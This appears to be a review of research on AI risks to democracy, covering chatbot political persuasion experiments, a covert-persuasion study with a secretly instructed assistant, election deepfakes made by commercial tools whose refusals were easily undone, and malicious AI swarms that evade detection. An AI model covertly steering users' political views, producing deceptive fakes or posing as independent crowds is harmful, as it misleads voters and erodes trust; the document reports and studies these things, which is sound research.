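# Advanced AI, democracy and human autonomy: the systemic risks, the case from benefits, and accountability

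## How people control their institutions, and what a systemic risk is

Advanced AI systems can hold a conversation, draft a legal brief, sort through a caseload and carry out tasks for users, and companies, governments and private citizens have adopted them quickly. Many researchers and officials, and some of the companies that build these systems, argue that this rapid adoption could weaken democratic institutions and people's control over their own lives, even if every system works as its makers intended. Others expect AI to make governments better informed and easier to deal with, and many writers hold both views. The debate takes its terms from political science, law and philosophy, and participants often use them loosely, especially "systemic risk".

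### The cycle of democratic control

In a democracy the people hold political power, but they mostly exercise it indirectly. The *democratic process* is the means by which they inform themselves, form judgements through debate, choose who governs, and correct or remove those in power. The people they choose, and the officials those people direct, make decisions that citizens live under, and owe citizens an account of what they did and why. If the account does not satisfy citizens, they can correct the policy or remove the people behind it through an election, a lawsuit, a complaint or a protest. What they learn informs their later judgements and choices.

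Damage to one link travels. Voters who hear a false account of a failed policy will punish the wrong people, and voters who know everything can still do little if the government has stopped needing their support. Researchers have described ways in which AI could interfere at every point:

| Link in the cycle | How AI could weaken it |
| --- | --- |
| Citizens learn | Faked recordings and invented crowds distort what people take to be true or popular |
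| They judge | Chatbots shift opinions in conversation; habitual reliance on AI wears down people's own reasoning |
| They choose | Faked messages mislead voters; a handover moves final authority over social decisions from people to AI |
| They live under decisions | Agencies automate rulings on individual cases, errors included |
| They receive an account | Officials cannot explain what an automated system decided, or say who answers for it |
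| They correct | Nobody with the power to change a decision hears the challenge; a few people who control powerful AI can ignore everyone else |

Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. It would strain every link in the cycle, the last one most.

Political scientists in the 1960s described government as a loop. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, a working draft of March 2026 by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, revives the idea with three stages. Citizens send in demands and information (input), institutions weigh them and decide (processing), and the decisions come back as rulings, policies and explanations (feedback). The paper's argument is about how the stages connect. Input has to affect what the institution does, and feedback has to be clear enough for people to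 dispute it and act on it. An agency can work efficiently at every stage and still fail if the stages are no longer connected. The paper acknowledges that real institutions often do several of these things at once.

### Two meanings of systemic risk

The European Union's 2024 AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Finally, it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to the people who use them. Because this definition applies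 to particular models, it determines which developers have the Act's heavier duties.

Researchers on democracy usually mean something broader by "systemic risk", closer to what economists mean when they talk about banks. A bank that sells assets in a panic is protecting itself sensibly, but when many banks do this, they drive prices down and ruin one another. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues offer a case from public administration. Suppose an agency invites comments on a proposed rule and checks every sender's identity, and most people now draft their comments with AI. Every comment is lawful and comes from a real citizen, but the agency still misreads the public. Officials have long treated fluent prose, careful argument and the volume of comments as rough signs of how much people know and care, and those signs no longer indicate either.

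A general definition can include both senses by describing a systemic risk as one that spreads through connected institutions or arises from many separate uses of AI together, even if no product is faulty. The two senses still apply to different cases. The Act probably would not cover a flood of comments from a dozen modest models, because no frontier capability produces it. It could cover a leading model that gave a novice real help with a biological weapon, even though one person did the harm.

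That last case is also misuse, in which somebody intends harm and the authorities can look for a culprit. In a sudden AI takeover, a system pursues its own goals and seizes control from people, so prevention depends on how developers train and contain it. In the broader kind of systemic risk, no person or AI system is trying to do harm or seize control, and there may be no decisive moment. Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, also affects this risk differently. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, some failures would persist even with perfectly aligned models, such as agencies being unable to read everything people send them. Alignment itself causes other failures. A model that has learned to please its user may harden the user's opinions, and any government office that buys a model also gets the values its developer built into it.

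The categories of risk are connected, since a state with weakened institutions will be worse at preventing misuse or a takeover. Public consultation has long favoured people with money and organisation behind them, and those who warn of systemic risk accept that institutions worked unevenly before AI. They claim that easily produced text and opaque decisions make old inequalities worse, and showing how much worse requires evidence on each mechanism.

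### Personal autonomy

Personal autonomy is a person's ability to form their own values and beliefs and to act on them with real options. Philosophers have proposed many conditions for it, and three matter most for AI. The first is competence, the capacity to understand a situation, reason about it and carry out a decision. The second is authenticity, which means that the values behind the decision are the person's own. One common test is whether the person would still endorse those values after learning how they acquired them. The third is having options worth choosing, without which competence and authenticity are not enough. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz gives the example of a man of sound mind who is trapped in a pit for life with enough food. He lacks autonomy because he can make only trivial choices, such as when to eat or whether to scratch his ear.

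Autonomy therefore differs from getting what one wants. Suppose an assistant guesses its user's wishes perfectly and fulfils them. If it also shaped those wishes without his noticing, or if he could no longer manage his affairs without it, he would be satisfied but less autonomous. Someone who knowingly makes a bad choice may be dissatisfied with the result but is still acting autonomously. The difference matters in practice because companies can measure satisfaction through ratings and return visits, but these don't show damage to authenticity. Autonomy also doesn't require people to do everything themselves. A woman who hands her tax return to an accountant gives up nothing important so long as she can judge the advice and switch accountants.

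### Accountability, legitimacy and domination

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, gave the most widely used account of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

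Suppose a welfare agency stops a family's payments on the advice of an AI system. The agency is the actor, and a court or a parliamentary committee can serve as the forum. Accountability can fail because the agency's staff do not know why the system flagged the family and so cannot explain the decision. The court may also lack the expertise to judge the explanation it gets, or the power to restore the money or penalise anyone. Identifying the actor is often hard too, because a developer trained the model, a contractor adapted it, the agency bought it and a caseworker clicked "approve". Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, following earlier work on government.

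A company that publishes a long safety report has been transparent, but by his definition it has not been accountable unless somebody can question it about the report and penalize it for what comes to light. Contestation, a narrower idea, means challenging a decision before someone who can change it. The family could win its payments back on appeal without anyone being held accountable for the system that stopped them.

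Legitimacy is the rightfulness of power, as distinct from how well its holder uses it. A usurper may run the railways well and still have no right to govern. Domination is being subject to a power that can interfere at will, even if it never does. The philosopher Philip Pettit, who did most to revive the idea, uses the example of a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but he could at any time, so the slave has to keep him in a good mood. On this view, a company or government whose AI treated everyone generously would still dominate them if nothing could stop it from doing otherwise.

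### Three kinds of effect on democracy

AI can both help and harm democracy. *The Impact of Advanced AI Systems on Democracy* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2025) sorts these effects into three kinds. Epistemic effects concern citizens' ability to make informed choices about representatives and issues. Material effects concern the mechanisms that put democracy into practice, such as elections. Foundational effects are changes to the principles underlying democracy, which tend to be slower and more diffuse and often follow from the other two kinds.

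*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, the 2024 preprint of the review by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, includes a hopeful epistemic example. In an experiment, American voters with opposing views on gun control talked online while a language model suggested less hostile ways to phrase their messages. The voters accepted about two thirds of the suggestions. When they did, ratings of the conversation and people's respect for an opponent's right to disagree both improved.

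As a material example, the preprint describes EagleAI, a tool that purports to find fraudulent voter registrations. Activists can use it to file mass challenges on weak evidence, and if they file just before the deadline, officials may not have time to reject the unfounded ones. At least one county in the US state of Georgia approved the tool for maintaining its voter rolls. The foundational example is an airline whose chatbot misinformed a customer. The airline tried to treat the chatbot as a legal entity responsible for its own decisions. A minister could try to shift responsibility to an AI system in the same way, and voters who can't tell whether a person or a machine made a decision don't know whom to vote out.

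The division is less dated than some of the evidence in it. The preprint's persuasion studies, for instance, used GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all several generations old.

### What 272 experts expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to compare 24 risks from AI, two of which bear directly on democratic control and autonomy. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. For each risk within their expertise, participants spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was by 2030. They did this for two scenarios, one in which the world carries on as now and one in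 which it takes pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

Power centralization, which the study defines as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, had a mean severity of 3.47 out of 5. Only three risks scored higher, each at 3.49, and the difference is too small to be meaningful. The panel estimated an 18% chance that power centralization would cause catastrophic harm under current practice (95% confidence interval 12.1% to 24.8%), and an 11% chance with precautions. When all the experts picked up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included it, and only weapons and cyberattacks were picked more often.

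Loss of human agency and autonomy ranked lower, outside the five most severe risks. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary of the study, defines it to include both people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. The panel put its chance of catastrophe between 5% and 10% if precautions are taken. One participant still chose it as a top concern, because they expected the world to neglect it during the years when the worst outcomes could still be avoided.

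The 18% covers catastrophic harm of any type, so it is not the chance that AI ends democracy. "Catastrophic" could mean global democratic collapse, more than a million deaths, or more than $100 billion in losses, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, told participants to apply the highest level that any type of harm reached. Some of them were clearly thinking about money. One justified a rating for power centralization by the losses that investors would suffer if large firms squeezed out AI start-ups. The 18% also leaves out some outcomes that most people would call a disaster for democracy, because an authoritarian takeover that stops short of global collapse counts as "severe", one level down.

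The scale is probably also biased towards dramatic risks over slow ones. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that security harms are easier to picture at each level than gradual social change. Overreliance on AI, which is closely related to loss of agency, ranked 20th of 24 for severity but 8th among the experts' top concerns. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the concerns may reflect something the scale misses, or that risks outside a person's own field may simply stand out more.

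The absolute numbers may also be unreliable. The participants were risk specialists with no proven record of forecasting, some volunteered, and 79% came from Europe or North America. Earlier research has found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than practised forecasters do. MIT argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. But that argument depends on the percentages being roughly right, and the study presents them as a summary of expert belief. The survey is better evidence of what informed people worry about, and where they disagree, than of the actual probabilities.

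The panel disagreed least about who is most exposed. It reached consensus that AI users are extremely vulnerable to power centralization, and it rated the wider public highly vulnerable to nearly every risk on the list. It assigned the main responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Aviation and medicine have the same split, since passengers and patients face the danger while engineers, manufacturers and regulators have to prevent it. Those industries have binding standards, enforcement and liability to make the responsible parties act. Saeri and colleagues judged that the equivalents for AI were still at an early stage or absent.

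## How conversations with AI change political opinions

Citizens form political judgements partly by talking with other people, and many now talk with chatbots too. Since 2025 researchers have measured how far a single conversation with a chatbot can move an opinion. In most of their experiments, participants rate a policy or a candidate, chat with an AI model instructed to argue for one side, and then give a second rating. The researchers compare these ratings with those of people who chatted about something neutral or heard the opposite case.

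The effects are large for political campaigning. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) notes that advertising realistically shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. But participants in the experiments are paid to talk to the AI, so the results don't show how many voters would do so without payment.

### Why a chatbot persuades

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest of these studies, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. The researchers gave the models eight persuasive strategies. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible.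 Two techniques with a good reputation among human campaigners did worse than that basic instruction: recasting the argument in terms of the listener's moral values, and "deep canvassing", in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

The number of checkable claims explains much of this. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared the strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the set-ups they tried, and for 75% among models that their developers had post-trained (post-training shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from general text).

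A chatbot can also fit its claims to what the person has just written. Conversations moved opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. Some of that advantage may come from a conversation having room for more claims. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that in the United States neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

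Giving a model background information about a person makes it only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models each participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions age, gender and party as well. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average. Microtargeting, or matching messages to a voter's profile, therefore appears to be a minor part of the problem, although fears about AI persuasion have often centred on it.

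How a model is trained affects its persuasiveness more than how much computing power is used to train it. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points, although they were thought to be the same size, whereas a tenfold increase in training computing power added only about 1.6. The researchers also built a second model to score draft replies for persuasiveness, so that the chatbot could send the best of at least twelve. With it, a small open model was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safeguards on a developer's largest models would therefore not stop a determined group with modest equipment from building a persuasive chatbot.

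The persuasive set-ups were also less accurate. Fact-checking, mostly automated, rated 81% of all claims accurate, but the accuracy of the newer GPT-4o's claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average set-up. David Rand, a senior author of the study, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model runs out of accurate evidence and "has to start grasping at straws".

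The false claims do not seem to make the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a campaign could require its model to be accurate and keep most of the persuasive effect.

### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, tested chatbot persuasion during real election campaigns. Each participant exchanged messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, the conversation moved preferences towards that candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The effect was largest among people who had favoured the other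 candidate, and about a third of the shift remained a month later.

Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table compares the answers of people who talked with a candidate's chatbot and people who talked with the rival's.

| Election | Participants | Gap in intended vote, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
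| Canada, 2025 | about 1,500 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 | about 2,100 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

These gaps combine the effects of two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so they overstate the effect of either one. From before to after the conversation, intended votes rose by 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump in the American experiment, and by 5.0 for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre in the Canadian one. Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points when the chatbot could not use facts and evidence. The same restriction made no detectable difference for Carney or for either Polish candidate, so the evidence that facts make chatbots more persuasive is less consistent here than in the British data.

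The American figures are probably small because most voters had made up their minds about Trump long before. When about 500 people in Massachusetts discussed a ballot measure on legalizing psychedelic drugs with a chatbot, the shift in support reached double digits. Talking with a chatbot that favored their own candidate also raised Harris and Trump supporters' stated likelihood of voting by about 2.5 points.

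In all three countries, the chatbots that backed the right-leaning candidate made more inaccurate claims, despite instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's press release on the study, *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

### From opinions to actions

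People can change their answers on a rating scale without changing what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots ask nearly 15,000 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A signature counted only if the person went to a separate website and entered a name and email address. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in a first experiment and 19.7 in a second.

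The set-ups that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the two effects were almost uncorrelated. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still added 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for mixing all the strategies. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already had. Studies that measure only opinions may therefore miss much of what a campaign wants from a chatbot, which is to get its own supporters to act. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and nobody has shown comparable effects on turnout.

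### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants were not told whether a person or an AI was writing to them. The AI models moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters, 5.9 further than professional canvassers and 8.2 further than ordinary online workers.

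Speed and length account for most of the AI's advantage. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. The researchers let 43 of the debaters return and practise against the AI that had beaten them, but this did not significantly improve their results. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The result therefore applies to typed exchanges between strangers, and a friend or a doorstep canvasser might do better than these experts did.

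AI was also better than professional canvassers at persuading people to donate. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and a conversation with AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the same charity. Participants were poor judges of accuracy, as their sense of whether their partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation.

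Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers followed up with participants five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to an undetectable level. A conversation held the week before an election will affect opinions on election day much more than one held months earlier.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

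The researchers in all of these experiments ensured that the persuasive conversation took place. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when it has to arise naturally. They worried that a company could quietly instruct its chatbot to favour one side, less clumsily than in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok inserted political claims into unrelated conversations.

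They built a general-purpose assistant, with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they divided 3,160 people at random into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had covert instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 used an unmodified assistant.
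- The remaining 632 used the unmodified assistant for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Under the covert instructions, the assistant was to bring up basic income only when it fit naturally, at most once per conversation, and in one or two sentences. The researchers chose the topic because few Americans hold firm views on it and because jobs and money come up often in conversation. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

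Even so, only a third of the covert group had seen basic income mentioned after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic subjects on the home screen. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention.

The covert campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. The 95% confidence interval for the covert effect runs from just below zero to 0.069, so the effect is statistically significant only on the one-sided test that the researchers had registered in advance. They also treated one question, on payments of $1,500 a month, as a yes-or-no vote. Covert persuasion shifted that vote by 1 percentage point (interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation shifted it by 21 (16.9 to 24.9).

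The rarity of persuasive conversations explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimate that among people whom the assistant argued with, the covert effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open one. People whose habits gave the assistant more chances to argue had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but their opinions moved no further. The assistant probably said too little in each conversation to persuade them. The sentences that named basic income came to a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. This fits the British finding that persuasion depends on the number of claims.

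### How many voters would have such a conversation

A rough calculation connects the laboratory results to an election:

*shift in the electorate = share of voters who have a persuasive conversation × effect of one conversation*

If 5% of voters had a conversation that shifted their support by 21 points, the overall result would move by about 1 point (0.05 × 21 = 1.05). On a yes-or-no ballot, this would change the margin by about 2 points, enough to decide a close vote. However, the 21-point shift was measured on a little-discussed policy, and the American presidential experiment found shifts closer to 2 points.

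| Share of voters reached | Effect of 21 points | Effect of 2 points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.21 points | 0.02 points |
| 5% | 1.05 points | 0.10 points |

The calculation doesn't account for changes in opinion fading over time, and it assumes that only one side has a chatbot. It also treats the people who talk to the chatbot as typical voters, when they may be the most politically engaged and so the hardest to persuade.

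Campaigns can raise the share by starting the conversation themselves. In the 2026 race for a Wisconsin Supreme Court seat, a Democratic-aligned group hired a company called Convos to text more than a million voters. According to Deseret News (2026), this produced over 10,000 chatbot conversations in less than three weeks, or about 1% of the people texted. The group targeted voters it had identified as undecided, Wisconsin Public Radio reported, and the text introduced the sender as a virtual assistant. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) reports a similar rate for another company, Vector Political, which said that 2.5 million texts had led to between 20,000 and 30,000 conversations. These figures come from the companies selling the service, and many of the conversations will have been short. Vector says that 5% to 10% of people reply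 and that 10% to 20% of those continue for ten texts or more, which would put long exchanges at 0.5% to 2% of recipients.

At that rate, a chatbot could shift the vote among the people it texts by about 0.2 points if each conversation had an effect of 21 points, and by 0.02 points if the effect were 2 points. The reach of these chatbots could still grow quickly. Convos worked on 10 campaigns in 2025, and by July 2026 it was about halfway to its target of more than 100 for the year. By late October, CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* described campaigns using AI texts to hear from more voters and sometimes to persuade them. Bayar (2026) warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* that such chatbots may give voters false information or make promises the candidate does not endorse.

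North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell recipients in the first message that they are dealing with a virtual assistant. This protects people from deception but may not make them harder to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make the messages less persuasive.

Voters may also bring up politics themselves. A Pew survey in June found that about half of American adults had used a chatbot and a quarter used one daily, CyberScoop reported. Elections are a tiny share of these conversations, but people have so many that the number about elections can still be substantial. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that elections accounted for 0.51% of American conversations with its Claude models in a week of September 2026. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74% of conversations concerned the midterm elections.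 That came to 1,501 conversations in eight weeks among 3,160 users, or nearly one for every two users.

### Do survey experiments overstate the danger?

Velez and colleagues conclude that they probably do, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The covert effect was small even though the researchers picked an issue on which opinions should move easily and paid people to keep chatting. They expect an even smaller effect on a polarized issue or in a prominent election, and the American results from Lin and colleagues are consistent with this.

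The cautious instructions may have made the experiment understate how much a company could change opinions. It tested brief remarks on one policy, the kind a company might use if it were trying very hard not to be noticed. It did not test a model trained to persuade, or one that draws on slanted sources whenever a user asks about politics. The exposure figure also depended on choices a company controls. A news story and some suggested topics nearly doubled it in three weeks.

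Velez and colleagues reply that a bolder effort would drive users away. Their evidence is modest. People in the covert group were slightly more likely to find the assistant biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. But they trusted it about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages.

Timing also makes the tenfold gap between the two effects hard to interpret. Participants gave their opinions immediately after the open conversation, but often days or weeks after a covert remark. The researchers dropped a planned four-week follow-up survey because the first covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the open conversation's 0.36 effect would have lasted. If that effect faded as fast as the shift in the American election experiment, about 0.12 would have remained after a month. Among people who had an opening for the topic within a day of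 the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, about three times the overall figure. That comparison was not randomized and the group was small, but it suggests that fading accounts for some of the gap.

When a vendor slips occasional remarks into a general-purpose assistant, the true effect is probably small, and the survey experiments are a poor guide to it. The yes-or-no result is still too imprecise to be very reassuring, since its interval reaches 3.7 points and many elections are decided by less. A campaign chatbot, however, argues openly with people who have chosen to reply, so the survey estimates are a reasonable starting point for the effect of each conversation. The main unknown is how many voters take part. Companies that sell the service told Javaid that their clients are reluctant to discuss it in public.

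## Faked content and false crowds in elections and public debate

AI can also affect voters who never talk to a chatbot. A campaign can fabricate a video of its opponent, and someone running thousands of AI accounts can make an unpopular opinion look popular. Because people know that recordings can be faked, a politician caught on a genuine one can claim that AI made it. Fabricated content is now common in American campaigns, but AI-run crowds remain mostly a forecast. The best evidence on false denials comes from survey experiments.

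### Deepfakes

A deepfake is AI-made audio, video or imagery that shows people doing or saying things they never did. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote in the state's primary. Campaigns now use the technique openly. In March 2026, the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an ad in which James Talarico, a Democrat running for the Senate in Texas, seemed to read out his own social media posts. PolitiFact reported that the posts were real but the footage was not. The label "AI-generated" appeared in the lower right corner, in a font that The Express Tribune (2026) called easy to miss. Checking an ad like this for false statements doesn't settle whether it misleads, because somebody else chose the tone and expression with which Talarico seemed to deliver his own words.

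Commercial AI tools do little to stop people from making such material. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests of popular tools that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Every tool produced convincing fakes, including a picture of someone stuffing mail ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters. Some refusals were easy to undo. When the researchers asked the image generator Runway for a scene of ballot tampering, it replaced the ballots with ordinary mail, and Google's Gemini then put the ballots back on request.

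Most of the chatbots also failed to recognize fakes, even ones they had made. By October, ChatGPT was responding to the same requests with cartoons. But Gemini had dropped its visible watermark, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April.

The tests show that fakes are easy to make, but they don't measure how many people would see or believe one. The best-known sceptics argue that most fakes fail because few people see or believe them.

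### The sceptics' case from 2024

Nearly half of the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, and many commentators predicted a wave of AI disinformation. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined cases that the magazine *WIRED* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. Campaigns often used AI to improve their own material, for example by translating a speech. Other uses were strange but probably fooled nobody. NPR (2024) reported that Indonesia's Golkar party had an AI version of the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, endorse its candidates.

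Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars in each of the 39 deceptive cases. An impersonator could have recorded the Biden call, for example. They also cite a News Literacy Project count of misinformation about the US election, in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut footage, appeared seven times as often as AI content.

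Kapoor and Narayanan's explanation is that the cost of making false content was never the main obstacle. The content still has to reach people, and AI does not make that cheaper. More fakes also compete for the same limited attention, and the people who accept them are mostly partisans who already agree with the message. Kapoor and Narayanan say this analysis may fit best in polarized countries with close races, where the parties already reach voters about equally well.

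*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) adds that even messages that reach people rarely change their votes. In one field experiment, 1.7 million persuadable American voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect. In another, researchers removed political ads from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on turnout or on how people felt about the candidates.

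### What the 2026 midterms changed

The sceptics were writing about a time when campaigns hardly used AI in advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of academics who track political ads, put spending on AI-made ads in the whole 2024 cycle at $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026). Its running count for 2026 grew quickly:

| Count published | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
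| --- | --- | --- |
| May | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| October | 220 | at least $137 million |

The September figures come from Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), and the October figures come from Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). After the election, Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026) gave a higher total and attributed 90% of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups.

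The project found ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring, so it certainly missed some. Its count includes any ad that used AI for its visuals, whether or not the ad was deceptive. In September, 69% of the ads carried no notice of AI use, up from 52% in May. No federal law requires such a notice, although at least 29 states had restricted or banned AI in campaign ads by midyear, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*.

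All ad spending for the cycle had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026). Even at $187 million, the AI ads that trackers identified made up less than 3% of that total.

Spending also doesn't show whether ads changed votes. The election results fit the headline of Javaid (2026), *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won his race, and Republicans, who ran most of the AI ads, suffered heavy losses. But these results can't isolate the effect of an ad. Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes, and a party that expects to lose may be more willing to try something new. A good estimate would need an experiment that showed the ads to some voters and not to others. Researchers have also lost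 access to much of the large-scale data on what people see on social media, as Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* explains.

The sceptics' claim about persuasion has held up better than their claim about distribution. No evidence from 2026 shows that a fabricated scene moves more votes than an ordinary attack ad, and ordinary ads move very few. But while campaigns that buy airtime pay to reach an audience, others have reached one without paying. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped an operation by Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. Ahmed says the operation aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and that some legitimate outlets published them. Nobody has reported how many people read the stories or what those readers believed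 afterwards.

Later in November, *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarized a meeting of researchers held at Georgetown University just before the vote. The researchers did not say that AI had changed the result. They were more concerned about election officials, who depend on public trust and cannot control what AI generates about their work. Many officials had little contact with AI companies and lacked the time or skill to use the tools themselves.

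### Crowds that do not exist

Besides fabricating videos of events, propagandists can fabricate crowds to mislead people about what others think. Governments tried this long before generative AI. In 2016, staff at Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts aimed at American voters. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that 1% of users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove some of the limits of relying on human staff, who are expensive, slow and unable to test many messages at once.

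They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, work towards a shared goal, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The agents map a social network, find communities open to a message and join them.
2. Each agent writes in the local style and posts at irregular times, so detection systems that look for identical or synchronized posts miss it.
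3. Agents in communities that normally disagree start to promote the same claim and like one another's posts.
4. Members see what looks like broad, independent agreement. Since people often follow their peers more than the evidence, some change their minds and repeat the claim themselves.
5. The operator measures the response, keeps the wording that works and tries again.

The fourth step would do the most damage to democratic debate, because agreement is only informative when people reach it independently, and a swarm can make copied opinions look independent. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If they judge separately, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if they all copy one source that is right 60% of the time, the majority will also be right only 60% of the time.

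Observers have seen parts of this process, but *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale.

| Part of the argument | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- |
| Invented people pass as real | News outlets published the Iranian operation's imaginary reporters |
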